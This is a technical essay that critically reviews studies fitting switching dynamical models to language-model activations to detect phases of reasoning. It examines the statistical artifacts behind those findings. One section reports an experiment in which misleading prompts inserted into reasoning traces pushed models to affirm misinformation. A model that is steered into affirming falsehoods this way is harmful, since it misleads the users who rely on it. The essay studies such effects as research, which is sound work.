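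*Predictive R-squared* ($R^2$) compares the errors of a model's predictions with the errors from always guessing the average:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (z_t - \hat z_t)^2}{\sum_t (z_t - \bar z)^2}.$$

It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for worse ones.

*Normalised mutual information* (NMI) measures how much one labelling of the sentences, such as the regimes, reduces uncertainty about another, such as the stage labels. It runs from 0 for unrelated labellings to 1 for identical groupings, even if the groups have different names. *Cohen's d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. By convention, 0.8 counts as large.

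### A straight line that passes for three phases

Suppose a trace has thirty sentences and its activation, reduced to one number, rises by the same amount at each:

$$z_t = 0.1t, \qquad t = 1, \dots, 30.$$

This is pure drift. An analyst describes it with three constant regimes, which predict 0.55 for sentences 1–10, 1.55 for sentences 11–20 and 2.55 for sentences 21–30.

The regimes score well. The variance of $n$ evenly spaced points is proportional to $n^2 - 1$, so 99/899, or 11%, of the variance remains inside the blocks of ten, and the regimes explain the other 89%. The regime changes only twice in 29 moves, so persistence is 27/29, or 0.93. Cohen's d between neighbouring blocks is 3.3.

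The analyst then tests whether it matters which regime goes with which sentence by rotating the labels, so that early sentences get the middle regime's prediction, middle sentences get the late one's, and late sentences get the early one's. $R^2$ falls from 0.89 to about −1.8, so the assignment appears to matter a great deal.

The analyst checks whether order matters by shuffling the sentences without changing their regimes. Nine of the 29 other sentences that could come next share the current one's regime, so expected persistence drops to 9/29 = 0.31. The regimes seem to depend on the order of the reasoning.

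This trace has no phases, yet it appears to pass all three checks because persistence is high and both swapping and shuffling make the results much worse. The swap only shows that the blocks have different averages, and the shuffle only shows that neighbouring sentences are similar. Both are true of anything that drifts. Harrasse and colleagues use versions of the swap and shuffle checks on real traces.

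Agreement with the stage labels would not show that the regimes are real phases either, because position alone predicts those labels much better than guessing. Even labelling each sentence "first half" or "second half" gives an NMI of 0.52 with the three regimes.

Persistence also depends on trace length. The same line cut into three equal blocks has a persistence of 0.82 with 12 sentences and 0.98 with 120. Reasoning models write much longer traces than ordinary chat models, so a comparison of their persistence has to account for length.

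A better baseline, the single linear rule $z_{t+1} = z_t + 0.1$, exposes the mistake because it predicts every activation perfectly from the one before. The three regimes looked good because $R^2$ compares them with the overall average, and almost any description of a drifting trajectory fits better than its average. The two published fits compare the switching model with a single linear rule, which rules out the error in this example.

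### A smooth curve that passes for two

A linear baseline is not enough if the drift follows a curve. Suppose the activation is a number between 0 and 1, and the size of each step depends on its current value:

$$z_{t+1} - z_t = 0.4\,z_t(1 - z_t).$$

Steps are tiny near 0, reach 0.1 in the middle and become tiny again near 1. One smooth law covers the whole range.

The analyst pools sentences from many traces, so that $z$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and tries to predict the step size. The curve rises and falls symmetrically, so the best straight line through it is flat, and a single linear rule explains none of the variation. Now let there be two linear regimes, split at 0.5:

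| Regime | Best linear rule for the step | Rule for the next activation |
|---|---|---|
| $z$ below 0.5 | 0.017 + 0.2$z$ | 0.017 + 1.2$z$ |
| $z$ above 0.5 | 0.217 − 0.2$z$ | 0.217 + 0.8$z$ |

Together they explain 94% of the variation. For a quadratic curve, the squared error around the best-fitting line is proportional to the fourth power of the interval's length, so halving the interval reduces the error to a sixteenth.

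In the lower regime, the activation accelerates away from its starting point, and in the upper regime it settles towards a resting value, so an analyst might well call them "exploring" and "converging". Swapping the two rules lowers $R^2$ from 0.94 to about −14. The regimes would also persist, since a trace that starts at 0.02 stays below 0.5 for its first eleven sentences, then crosses 0.5 and stays above it.

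Three equal regimes would explain 98.8% of the variation and four would explain 99.6%. As regimes are added, the gain over the linear rule rises steeply and then flattens, which makes two or three look like the natural number. Harrasse and colleagues found that their gains also taper after a few regimes, and took this as support for a small number of regimes over one linear rule. Their result is good evidence against one linear rule, but it isn't evidence for regimes in particular, because a smooth curve gives the same taper.

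Using BIC to choose the number of regimes doesn't solve the problem. Each extra regime lets the model follow the curve a little more closely, and the resulting gain in fit grows in proportion to the number of sentences, while the penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number. With enough data, BIC will therefore keep favoring more regimes even when the process has none.

The gain in $R^2$ also depends on the target, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which target was used. If the analyst predicts the next activation instead of the step, the single linear rule already has an $R^2$ of 0.989, because the current activation accounts for most of the variance in the next one. The two regimes raise it to 0.999.

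*Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) includes an example of a switching model dividing smooth motion into regimes. The paper extends the switching model so that the chance of a switch can depend on the current position, and tests it on two simulated systems. The first had four regimes that moved a point around an oval track, and the method recovered them. The second was the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos governed by three smooth equations. The method divided its space in half, into two regimes with linear, rotating motion.

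Linderman and colleagues present the second result as a success, and it is one for their purpose. They describe switching models as "a tractable approximation to complicated nonlinear dynamical systems", and the two regimes approximate the Lorenz system well even though its equations never change. Pohle and colleagues similarly note that switching models can forecast share returns well, although it is unreasonable to assume a finite number of market states.

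Approximating a curve by straight pieces can also create switches that look meaningful. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) points out that a fitted model may oscillate between regimes when a trajectory passes near a boundary. In a reasoning trace, this could easily look like the reasoning model alternating between planning and checking.

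### What a fair baseline needs

If a switching model beats a linear baseline, that shows only that one linear rule is inadequate. The equally flexible smooth model that claim 6 calls for must therefore be *nonlinear*. In the curved example, adding a $z^2$ term to the linear rule gives perfect predictions, so there is no need for regimes.

In 40 dimensions, a full quadratic rule needs 820 product terms for each of 40 outputs, or 32,800 extra parameters, which is more than three times as many as the four-regime model has. A switching model can therefore beat the quadratic rule because it describes a bend with fewer parameters. A small neural network would be a fairer comparison. With one hidden layer of about 110 units and a noise term, it has roughly as many parameters as the four-regime model. Gaussian processes, which fit smooth curves without fixing a formula in advance, are another option.

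In one case study, Carson and Reisizadeh do compare the switching model with a nonlinear model, a recurrent neural network, but a network can do worse because it had too little data or training. Testing both models on simulated smooth data would reveal this problem, as it revealed the unfair ramping model in the LIP dispute.

In both worked examples, the current activation $z$ determines the regime, so the regime is just a name for a region. But if two sentences have the same activation and reliably move in different directions depending on which regime the trace entered earlier, a switching model can represent this and a smooth function of $z$ alone can't. Even then, the missing information might be a slow continuous variable that the projection dropped, so the smooth model used for comparison should take several past activations as input, not only the latest one.

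### Regimes that already know the answer

The timing of the regime estimate can also mislead the analyst. *Inferring Multi-Timescale Neural Dynamics with Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2026) distinguishes *filtered* regime probabilities, which use the activations up to the present, from *smoothed* ones, which use the whole trace. In the red-and-blue example, the filtered probability of blue was 0.51 and the smoothed one was 0.90.

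Smoothed probabilities are the right choice for describing a finished trace, but scoring predictions with them is a mistake because they are calculated using the activation that the model is supposed to predict.

If every step is random noise drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, past steps don't help predict the next one. But suppose an analyst sorts the steps by sign afterwards into an "up" regime and a "down" regime, then predicts each step by the average of its regime. The regimes then explain $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the variance, whereas predictions using only past information would explain none.

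A fitted switching model would usually leak less than that, because its transition matrix makes a regime change at every sentence unlikely. The leak is largest when regimes are short, which is also when claims about phases are weakest. On the straight line with three blocks, where the regimes are long, predicting each sentence from the previous sentence's regime lowers $R^2$ only from 0.89 to 0.88.

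An honest forecast uses the forward pass alone. The analyst takes the filtered probabilities at sentence $t$, applies $T$ to get the probabilities for the next regime, and averages the regimes' predictions:

$$\hat z_{t+1} = \sum_j P(s_{t+1}=j \mid z_1,\dots,z_t)\,(A_j z_t + b_j).$$

The rules should come from other traces. Holding out traces alone does not prevent the leak, because a backward pass over a held-out trace still uses information from later in that trace.

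The published scores may not meet this standard. Carson and Reisizadeh define the probabilities behind their predictions as depending only on the past, but say they computed them by forward-backward inference, which in their appendix uses the whole trace. Harrasse and colleagues also assign regimes from whole traces, so they need a different method to steer a model as it writes, when the future activations do not exist yet.

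### Projections that pull neighbours together

The projection can also produce some of the persistence. Principal component analysis ignores the order of the sentences, but Harrasse and colleagues mainly use a contrastive encoder based on CEBRA, a method from neuroscience. The encoder is a small neural network trained to give similar outputs for neighbouring sentences and different outputs for sentences that are far apart or belong to different problems.

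Such training favours whatever changes slowly. An activation vector has thousands of dimensions, and some combination of them will almost certainly vary slowly along a trace, even if most of the vector changes abruptly from sentence to sentence. The encoder is trained to find that combination, so a switching model fitted to its output will tend to have long-lasting regimes. How long they last partly reflects how well the encoder learned its task.

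Shuffling the sentences after the projection cannot detect this, because it destroys both the order the encoder imposed and any order that was there before, so persistence falls in either case. A stricter test would shuffle the raw activations first, train a new encoder on the shuffled sequence and check whether persistence returns on traces the encoder has not seen.

Another control, which Harrasse and colleagues ran, keeps the true order but trains the encoder on random pairs of sentences from the same trace instead of neighbouring ones. In one ordinary model, persistence on grade-school word problems fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so a good part of the persistence came from the choice of pairs.

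## Four regimes in the reasoning of ordinary chat models

The earlier of the two published fits, by Carson and Reisizadeh, reports four regimes in models that were not trained to reason. It appeared in 2025 at *The 2nd Workshop on Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Its main aim was to predict when a model will enter a bad state, such as affirming a falsehood. *A Stochastic Dynamical Theory of LLM Self-Adversariality* (Carson, 2025), from a few months earlier, described the severity of bias or toxicity in a model's reasoning as a single number between 0 and 1 that drifts and fluctuates randomly as the trace grows. Carson and Reisizadeh apply the same physics to recorded activations and add the regimes.

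### From jumps to four clusters

The eight models are Llama-2 (13 and 70 billion parameters), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Mistral-7B, Phi-3-Medium, Qwen1.5-7B and DeepSeek-67B, all older than the first reasoning models. They answered questions from benchmarks of grade-school mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. The abstract mentions seven benchmarks, but the results tables list eight. The answers yielded about 9,800 traces and 40,000 transitions between consecutive sentences. The activations were taken from the final layer.

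The analysis then goes as follows.

1. Subtract each sentence's vector from the next to get a *jump*, $\Delta h_t = h_{t+1} - h_t$, and discard the small jumps.
2. Find the 40 directions along which the jumps vary most. These hold about half of the variance.
3. Fit one linear rule to everything. Its $R^2$ is about 0.51.
4. Look at the errors that this rule leaves. Along many of the 40 directions they have several peaks, where a single noisy linear process would give one.
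5. Describe the errors with a Gaussian mixture, which treats them as a sum of bell-shaped clouds. The fit settled on four clouds.
6. Fit a switching model with four regimes.

In the switching model, the active regime $s$ moves the activation only within the 40 directions, which form the columns of a matrix $V$:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t + V\left(M_s V^\top h_t + b_s\right) + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the four regimes correspond to decomposing the problem, synthesising an answer, exploring, and getting stuck in a failure loop. These names are interpretations. The researchers don't compare the regimes with labelled sentences in any of the ablations, transfer tests or appendices, so it's unknown whether the "decomposition" regime contains more decomposition than the others.

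They justify the step from peaks to regimes with an analogy from physics. A particle moves in a landscape with two valleys while random kicks push it about:

$$dx = -U'(x)\,dt + \sqrt{2D}\,dW, \qquad U(x) = \tfrac{a}{4}x^4 - \tfrac{b}{2}x^2.$$

The valleys lie at $\pm\sqrt{b/a}$, the ridge between them has height $b^2/4a$, and $D$ is the strength of the kicks. In the long run the particle's position has density proportional to $e^{-U(x)/D}$. This density has two peaks at any noise level, because the bottoms of the valleys are always the most likely places. Carson and Reisizadeh state that it has two peaks when $D$ is below the height of the ridge, but that condition is unnecessary. Low noise makes crossings rare, since their rate is roughly proportional to $e^{-b^2/(4aD)}$. Reducing $D$ from a quarter of the ridge's height to an eighth cuts the rate about 55-fold without moving the peaks,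 so the peaks alone are very weak evidence of how long a mode lasts.

The analogy also weakens the case for the switching model, because the particle obeys a single smooth law, with force $bx - ax^3$ everywhere and no hidden regime. A switching model with one linear rule per valley would fit the particle's motion well, but a single linear rule with an added $x^3$ term would fit it better. The valleys would still be lasting modes in an ordinary sense, so a system like this could satisfy the claims about clusters and persistence (2 and 3) but fail the comparison with a smooth model (6).

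### Other sources of the peaks

Discarding small jumps can create peaks. Suppose jumps along a single direction follow one bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst drops every jump smaller than 0.5. That removes 38% of the data, all of it from the middle, and leaves a peak on each side of a gap. The effect is much weaker with thousands of directions, because a jump can be near zero along one direction and still be long overall. Subtracting the linear rule blurs the gap further. Still, repeating the analysis without the filter would be an easy way to check for this effect.

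Pooling is probably the bigger problem. The four clusters come from data that combine different models and tasks, all fitted with a single linear rule. Suppose two models drift steadily over the same range of activations, one by 1 per sentence and the other by 3. The best common rule predicts a drift of about 2, so its errors cluster near −1 and +1. An analyst who ignored which model produced each trace would see two regimes, and no trace would switch between them, because each trace comes from a single model.

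Wording can have the same effect within one model. If each sentence's vector were unrelated to the previous one and depended only on whether the sentence was a calculation, a statement of fact or a final answer, the linear rule could do no better than predict the average vector, and its errors would have one peak for each type of sentence. The clusters would be real, but they would reflect differences in the text. Gaussian mixtures also split a single cloud of points into several clusters when the cloud is lopsided or has long tails.

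The same imaginary trace of unrelated sentences affects how to read the $R^2$ of 0.51. According to the tables, $R^2$ measures predictions of the next hidden state, in which case the trace would score 0. But the fitting equations predict the jump. If $R^2$ was computed on jumps, the trace would score 0.5, because the current vector accounts for half of the variance in the difference between two independent vectors. An $R^2$ of 0.51 would then be hardly any evidence of dynamics.

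Using the final layer makes the wording problem worse, since activations there are already close to a prediction of the next token. Harrasse and colleagues preferred middle layers for their main analysis because, they argue, final-layer representations tend to collapse into a few modes of token prediction. Some of the peaks might therefore reflect whether the next word is likely to be a number, a name or "So".

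The traces are also short. Forty thousand transitions over 9,800 traces is about four transitions, or five sentences, per trace, so the opening and closing transitions make up half of the data in a typical trace. The four regimes could be little more than the first, second, third and fourth steps, and Carson and Reisizadeh report no test that would rule this out. That possibility is plausible because Gupta and Kumar, in *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, fitted the same kind of model to a reasoning model and found that the fitted states followed position and token type.

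Short traces also leave almost no room for lasting phases. If a regime has a persistence of 0.9, 73% of traces with four transitions will stay in one regime throughout. Most differences between regimes would then be differences between traces, and so perhaps between tasks or models. If persistence is 0.5, most traces change regime, but each regime lasts only two steps on average. Neither result would look like a model that sets up a problem, works on it for a while and then checks it.

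### What the regimes add to prediction

Carson and Reisizadeh removed parts of their model one at a time and scored each variant on held-out data to find out which parts matter.

| Variant | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Full model: four regimes, 40 directions | 0.74 |
| Four regimes, no projection | 0.60 |
| One regime, 40 directions | 0.58 |
| One linear rule, for reference | 0.51 |
| Four regimes, each with a constant jump | 0.35 |

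To test for phases, the relevant comparison is between the four-regime model, which scores 0.74, and the one-regime model, which scores 0.58, because they differ only in the number of regimes. Going from one regime to four removes 38% of the remaining error. However, the paper's text gives 0.68 for the four-regime model, which would make the reduction 24%. The score of the variant without a projection isn't comparable with the others because that variant has to predict the whole vector, including directions that may be mostly noise.

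In the bottom row's variant, each regime adds a fixed jump regardless of the current activation. This is close to using the four clusters alone, and it predicts much worse than a single linear rule with no clusters. The model's success depends on having different linear rules in different regimes, but a switching model would also use different linear rules to approximate a smooth curve. The table includes no smooth nonlinear model, so it can't distinguish discrete regimes from smooth nonlinear dynamics.

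The 0.74 may also be too high if the regime probabilities used to calculate it were based on the whole trace, including later steps, as the appendix implies. This would matter more in short traces, where earlier steps provide little information about the next regime.

The projection onto 40 directions is another weak point. In the appendix, Carson and Reisizadeh try to bound how much movement in the discarded directions affects movement in the 40 that remain. This "leakage" should be far below 1 for the 40 directions to form a self-contained system. But the first term of the bound is already about 0.50 by their own estimate, and it should be about 0.71 if the discarded directions hold half of the variance, because the term is the square root of that share. They acknowledge that they chose 40 directions for tractability. With a bound this loose, some apparent changes of regime could come from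 the directions they discarded.

### Transfer between models and tasks

In another set of tests, they fitted a four-regime model to one language model on one task and scored it elsewhere.

| Where the fitted model is tested | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Same language model, same task | 0.69 to 0.74 |
| Same language model, different task | 0.60 to 0.66 |
| Smaller model of the same family (Gemma-7B to Gemma-2B) | 0.55 |
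| Model from a different family | 0.28 to 0.48 |

Each of these fits uses a single model and task and still predicts well, which partly answers the objection about pooling. The answer would be stronger if the tables also gave a one-regime model's score on the same data. Carson and Reisizadeh say the switching model often beats a simple linear one, even across families, but they don't show the comparison.

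The good transfer between tasks shows that something about each model's dynamics is stable. It is weaker evidence that the regimes are stable, because a single linear rule might transfer just as well.

Scores across model families are hard to interpret. Language models of different sizes have activation vectors with different numbers of dimensions, and the first principal component of Llama-2's activations has no natural counterpart in Mistral's. If the analyst matches components by rank, most of the fitted structure should be meaningless in the new model. Something generic could still transfer, such as how strongly the leading components carry over from one sentence to the next. That would give a modest positive $R^2$ without any shared phases.

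### Two-peaked beliefs

The paper's strongest evidence for lasting modes comes from a separate experiment on misinformation. Carson and Reisizadeh used Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT to collect about 3,000 traces, each about 50 sentences long, on twelve themes, including vaccines, conspiracy theories and financial myths. For each theme, they collected clean traces that began from neutral questions and poisoned traces in which they inserted misleading prompts at chosen steps.

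After every sentence they asked the model a true-or-false question about the misinformation and computed a belief score:

$$\text{belief} = \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}.$$

The scores were mostly near 0 or near 1. Traces either stayed factual or moved sharply towards affirming the false claim, so the switching model had three regimes: factual (below 0.2), transitional, and misinformed (above 0.8). The inserted prompts made traces much more likely to enter the misinformed regime, and that regime's rule then moved the activations further towards affirmation. The most interesting traces stayed factual at first after a misleading prompt and shifted abruptly later, because the shift didn't coincide with new input.

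The belief score tends to show two peaks even when the data behind it has only one. It is the logistic function of the difference between the model's raw scores for "True" and "False", so large positive differences end up near 1 and large negative ones near 0. Suppose the differences follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 4. The model is then most often near indecision, yet 73% of the belief scores fall below 0.2 or above 0.8. A histogram of the raw differences would show whether the model's belief really has two peaks.

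The comparison with other methods does include a nonlinear model, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a small network that carries a summary of the past from step to step. But the text and the table report different baselines:

| Predicting the next activation ($R^2$) | In the text | In the table (Llama-2, Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| One linear rule | about 0.45 | 0.35, 0.33 |
| GRU | 0.57 to 0.58 | 0.48, 0.46 |
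| Three-regime switching model | 0.72, 0.69 | 0.72, 0.69 |

The same happens with predictions of the final belief, where the switching model is right 88% of the time for Llama-2 and 85% for Gemma. The baselines are 62% to 78% in the text but 52% to 68% in the table. In both cases, the switching model's lead is about ten points larger in the table. The comparison also lacks a useful baseline that predicts the final belief only from whether the trace was poisoned, which might do quite well.

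The GRU predicts clearly worse than the switching model even on the more generous figures, which is suspicious. Any forecast that a switching model makes from past activations is a function of those activations, and a GRU with 256 units should be able to learn a good approximation to it, especially since it has about 240,000 parameters and the switching model has about 7,400. The GRU may have had too little training, or the switching model's regime estimates may have used later activations. Either would make the gap a poor measure of how discrete the dynamics are.

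Carson and Reisizadeh also simulated traces from the fitted model, and the simulated belief shifts resembled the real ones in timing and size. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, showed no significant difference between the simulated and real final scores. However, the simulations of poisoned traces include displacements they had measured from real poisoned traces, so part of the resemblance comes from reusing real data.

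Even if the belief regimes are real, they describe the model's stance towards a claim. That stance could stay the same while the model plans, calculates and checks, so the regimes are not phases of reasoning in the sense used here.

### How much of the case for phases it carries

The study directly supports only part of one of the seven claims, claim 6, by showing that four linear rules predict held-out activations better than one. The peaks suggest clusters (claim 2), but they are peaks in the errors of a jump model and could have several ordinary causes. The belief experiment offers some evidence of lasting modes with abrupt changes (claim 3), but only for beliefs. The study has no stage labels, so it cannot test claim 1, and it does not test whether position and wording explain the regimes (claim 5). The transfer scores show that the fitted rules still predict activations, but not that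 a fresh fit would recover the same boundaries (claim 4). The misleading prompts changed the model's behaviour by changing its input, whereas a test of claim 7 would have to change the activations while keeping the text the same.

No one appears to have published a refit of the same eight models. Carson and Reisizadeh released only aggregate statistics and withheld the fitted models because they were concerned that others could use them to search for prompts that manipulate a model's beliefs. This makes it hard for other researchers to resolve the discrepancies between the paper's text and tables.

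Harrasse and colleagues, who cite the paper as concurrent work, come closest to an independent check. They tried a similar combination of principal components and a switching model on their own traces, but the regimes it found tended to be fragmented and short-lived, which was one reason they adopted a contrastive encoder. With that encoder, on ordinary models without reasoning training, regimes lasted between 2.2 and 6.5 sentences on average across two mathematics benchmarks. Switching improved $R^2$ over a single linear rule by 0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.16 in the cited paper's ablation table, or 0.10 if the 0.68 in its text is right. The advantage over one linear rule therefore seems to hold in other ordinary models, though it is smaller and the regimes often end after two or three sentences.

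## Persistent states in models trained to reason

Carson and Reisizadeh studied models without reasoning training, so the regimes they found are at best indirect evidence about reasoning models. Harrasse and colleagues compared reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from. They report that reasoning training gives a model's activations a richer set of regimes, which they call latent policy states, and that these regimes affect how well the model reasons.

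### Four pairs of models

Three of the four pairs each consist of one of DeepSeek's distilled versions of R1 and the base model it was trained from: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The fourth pair is the reasoning model QwQ-32B and its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Gupta and Kumar reached the opposite conclusion on the same distilled Llama.

The models in a pair have the same size and architecture, but each wrote its own answers to the questions, and reasoning models typically write longer traces with more doubts and checks. A difference in regimes could therefore come from the weights or from the text. Recording both models' activations on the same traces, regardless of which model wrote them, would have separated these two causes.

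The questions came from GSM8K and SVAMP (school word problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects). Harrasse and colleagues split each response into sentences at the punctuation and kept the vector at each sentence's last token. Averaging over all the tokens gave them weaker regimes and worse predictions. Using the last token also reduces the wording problem a little, since most sentences end in similar punctuation. The problem remains because the attention heads have already moved information from the whole sentence into that vector.

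Although the paper favors middle layers, its main table uses the last layer of each model for the three smaller pairs. The choice of layer may not matter much for the comparison, because the paper's most consistent measure differs in the same direction whether it is averaged over middle or last layers.

### The contrastive projection

Harrasse and colleagues modelled their contrastive encoder on CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2022), in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis*, developed for recordings from animals' brains. For each sentence $t$, with a neighbour $t^+$ (the *positive*) and distant or unrelated sentences $t^-$ (the *negatives*), training minimises

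$$-\log \frac{\exp(\tilde z_t \cdot \tilde z_{t^+}/\tau)}{\exp(\tilde z_t \cdot \tilde z_{t^+}/\tau) + \sum_{t^-}\exp(\tilde z_t \cdot \tilde z_{t^-}/\tau)},$$

where $\tilde z$ is the encoder's output scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. The loss is small when a sentence lies much closer to its neighbour than to the negatives.

CEBRA can represent continuous data without forcing it into clusters. Schneider and colleagues applied it to hippocampal neurons in rats running back and forth along a 1.6-metre track, using only time to choose the pairs, and got a continuous loop that matched the rat's position. A switching model fitted to that loop would still divide it into separate segments.

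There is also a theoretical problem with fitting the dynamics after training the encoder. González Laiz, Schmidt and Schneider (2024), in *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification*, proved that contrastive learning of this kind can't in general recover the rules by which a system moves. The loss treats no movement at all as the ideal step, so the encoder distorts the movement that the analyst wants to study. (Schneider is one of CEBRA's authors.)

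They tested this on simulated data that followed switching linear rules. An encoder trained like CEBRA recovered the true hidden positions with an $R^2$ of 0.77, compared with 0.995 for an encoder that learned the switching rules at the same time. Harrasse and colleagues' procedure resembles the CEBRA-like one. The problem disappears when random noise is much larger than the systematic movement. This may be the case here, because the switching models fitted to real traces leave between a third and three quarters of the variance unexplained.

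### What changed after reasoning training

The main comparison uses four measures. The first is persistence. The second is the effective number of regimes, which counts a regime for less if the model rarely uses it. The third, transition structure, is the average distance between each row of the transition matrix and a row of equal probabilities:

$$D_i = \tfrac12 \sum_j \left|T_{ij} - \tfrac1K\right|.$$

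The last is the spectral gap, which is small when the chain's starting regime affects its later regimes for a long time. The table gives averages over the four benchmarks, with the base model first.

| Pair | Effective regimes | Persistence | Transition structure | Spectral gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.10 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
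| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Qwen-32B / QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.14 → 0.11 |

Transition structure rises in all 16 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The other measures are less consistent. Llama's regimes become more persistent but do not increase in number, while the number of regimes roughly doubles in the two smaller Qwen models with almost no change in persistence. The spectral gap falls on average in each pair, but rises slightly for Qwen-14B on two benchmarks. Harrasse and colleagues acknowledge this variation and base their case mainly on transition structure, which they say shows "more differentiated" transitions.

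But transition structure is hardly a separate measure from persistence. The distance $D_i$ equals the total amount by which entries in row $i$ exceed $1/K$. If only the probability of staying in the same regime exceeds $1/K$, then $D_i$ is that probability minus $1/K$. For Llama-8B, persistence minus one over the effective number of regimes is 0.48 before training and 0.60 after, exactly the values reported for transition structure. The same subtraction comes within 0.02 of the reported value for all eight models.

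The measure can therefore rise even if the order of regimes doesn't change. With five regimes and a staying probability of 0.83, the probabilities of moving to the other four add up to 0.17. None of them can exceed 0.2, so the order in which regimes follow each other doesn't affect the score. A model that always switched from planning to computing to checking would score the same as one that switched to a regime at random.

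For the two smaller Qwen pairs, the increase comes almost entirely from the larger number of regimes. That number was selected using BIC, and reasoning models write more sentences per problem, so some of the extra regimes may just reflect the extra data.

The comparison is fairer with the number of regimes fixed. When Harrasse and colleagues gave both models five regimes, persistence was higher in the reasoning model in all 12 combinations they tested, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.66 in the other model. This result supports the claim in their title better than the main table does.

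### The controls

Reasoning models solve more problems than base models, but this doesn't explain the difference in persistence. Harrasse and colleagues found the difference again when they repeated the analysis, still with five regimes, on GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved. For Qwen-14B, on 1,116 problems, the average unbroken stretch in one regime lasted 2.86 sentences in the base model and 8.65 in the reasoning model. For Qwen-1.5B, on 1,065 problems, the averages were 2.18 and 4.73 sentences.

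Next they shuffled the sentences within each trace after the projection and refitted the switching model. On GSM8K, the stretches for the reasoning version of Qwen-14B shortened from 7.98 sentences to 3.04. In all 12 combinations, the reasoning model's lead over the base model was larger in the true order than in the shuffled order. Smooth drift also passes this check, so the result is not evidence for discreteness. Raw persistence needs to be compared with a chance level, because shuffled traces from the base Llama still had stretches of 4.55 sentences on GSM8K.

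Training the encoder on random pairs from the same trace, instead of neighbours, lowered average persistence from 0.66 to 0.58 in the base models but only from 0.81 to 0.79 in the reasoning models. Persistence was still higher in the reasoning models in all 12 combinations. This is the best evidence that the difference between the models doesn't come from pairing neighbours.

However, the new pairs introduce another source of persistence. Training an encoder to match any two sentences from one trace encourages it to map the whole trace to one place, which keeps the trace in one regime. The reasoning models' states may persist simply because their activations identify the problem more strongly. A random projection would avoid both kinds of pairing.

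Harrasse and colleagues describe their fit as including a prior that favours persistence, but in their equations the prior adds the same amount to every entry of the transition matrix, which pulls all the probabilities towards equality. When they varied the prior's strength and then removed it, the effective number of regimes changed by at most 0.10. Because the prior never favoured persistence, removing it could not reveal a bias towards persistence.

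The short-lived regimes that Harrasse and colleagues found with PCA are more worrying, because the switching model sometimes predicted about as well with PCA as with the encoder. They say the base and reasoning models still differed in the same general way, which helps their comparison. But how long the regimes last depends on the projection, and they present these results only as plots.

Harrasse and colleagues defend the encoder with a mathematical criterion for when it should beat PCA. Their proof compares upper limits on the prediction error under each projection, which doesn't establish which error is smaller. By this criterion, the encoder won in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models but only 4 of 16 for base models, though they state elsewhere in the paper that it won in all of them. If the encoder suits reasoning models better, it could itself widen the gap in persistence. They also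 prove that errors in identifying regimes can lower measured persistence, so regimes that are merely harder to tell apart may look shorter.

They also tested whether the sequence of regimes behaves like a Markov chain, in which applying the transition matrix twice predicts the regime two sentences later. Sequences from the reasoning models did much better than randomly permuted ones, but steady drift along a straight line, divided into three blocks of ten sentences, would too. A sentence in the first block has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another from that block, so applying the matrix twice predicts a 0.81 chance of being in the same block two sentences later, and the true figure is 0.80. The distribution of durations would be a better test, because stretches of a Markov regime vary greatly in length and many are short, while equal blocks of drift all last equally long.

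Finally, they trained one encoder on GSM8K, applied it unchanged to the other benchmarks and fitted four regimes to each. The transition matrices for GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro had a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. Persistent chains can easily reach that level. For example, two chains that each remain in their current regime with probability 0.8 have a similarity of 0.88, even if one always moves to a fixed next regime and the other moves to a random one. A more impressive result is that rules fitted on one of these three benchmarks outperformed a single linear rule on another. This is evidence of a stable nonlinearity in the dynamics, though a smooth one would transfer too. MATH-500 was less consistent with the other benchmarks.

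### Length and position

None of these controls accounts for trace length. If activations drift steadily and the switching model cuts the drift into five equal blocks, each block lasts a fifth of the trace. Base traces of 14 sentences and reasoning traces of 43, both plausible lengths for a school word problem, would then produce about the same durations as Qwen-14B's 2.86 and 8.65 sentences, with no change in how the activations move.

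Length probably doesn't fully explain the persistence. Harrasse and colleagues describe reasoning chains as longer on MATH-500 than on GSM8K, yet the reasoning version of Qwen-14B has shorter stretches on MATH-500 (3.45 sentences versus 7.98). Some of their plotted trajectories also return to regimes they had left, which wouldn't happen with steady drift in one direction. Still, they could easily have compared the models on traces of equal length.

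They also report no control for position in the trace. In the plots of reasoning models, traces tend to start in one distinct cluster and end in another, so position would presumably predict at least the first and last regimes well. An analyst could measure this by predicting the regimes of new traces from sentence number and trace length. A switching model would have to outperform a smooth model given the same two numbers. Claim 5 remains untested for these regimes until someone runs that comparison.

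### A small gain, and larger in base models

In all six comparisons with reported numbers, the switching model improved less on a single linear rule after reasoning training than before it. The improvement should have grown if reasoning training makes a model's internal dynamics more discrete. The table shows the improvements in $R^2$.

| Model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, reasoning | MATH-500, base | MATH-500, reasoning |
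|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.062 | 0.049 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
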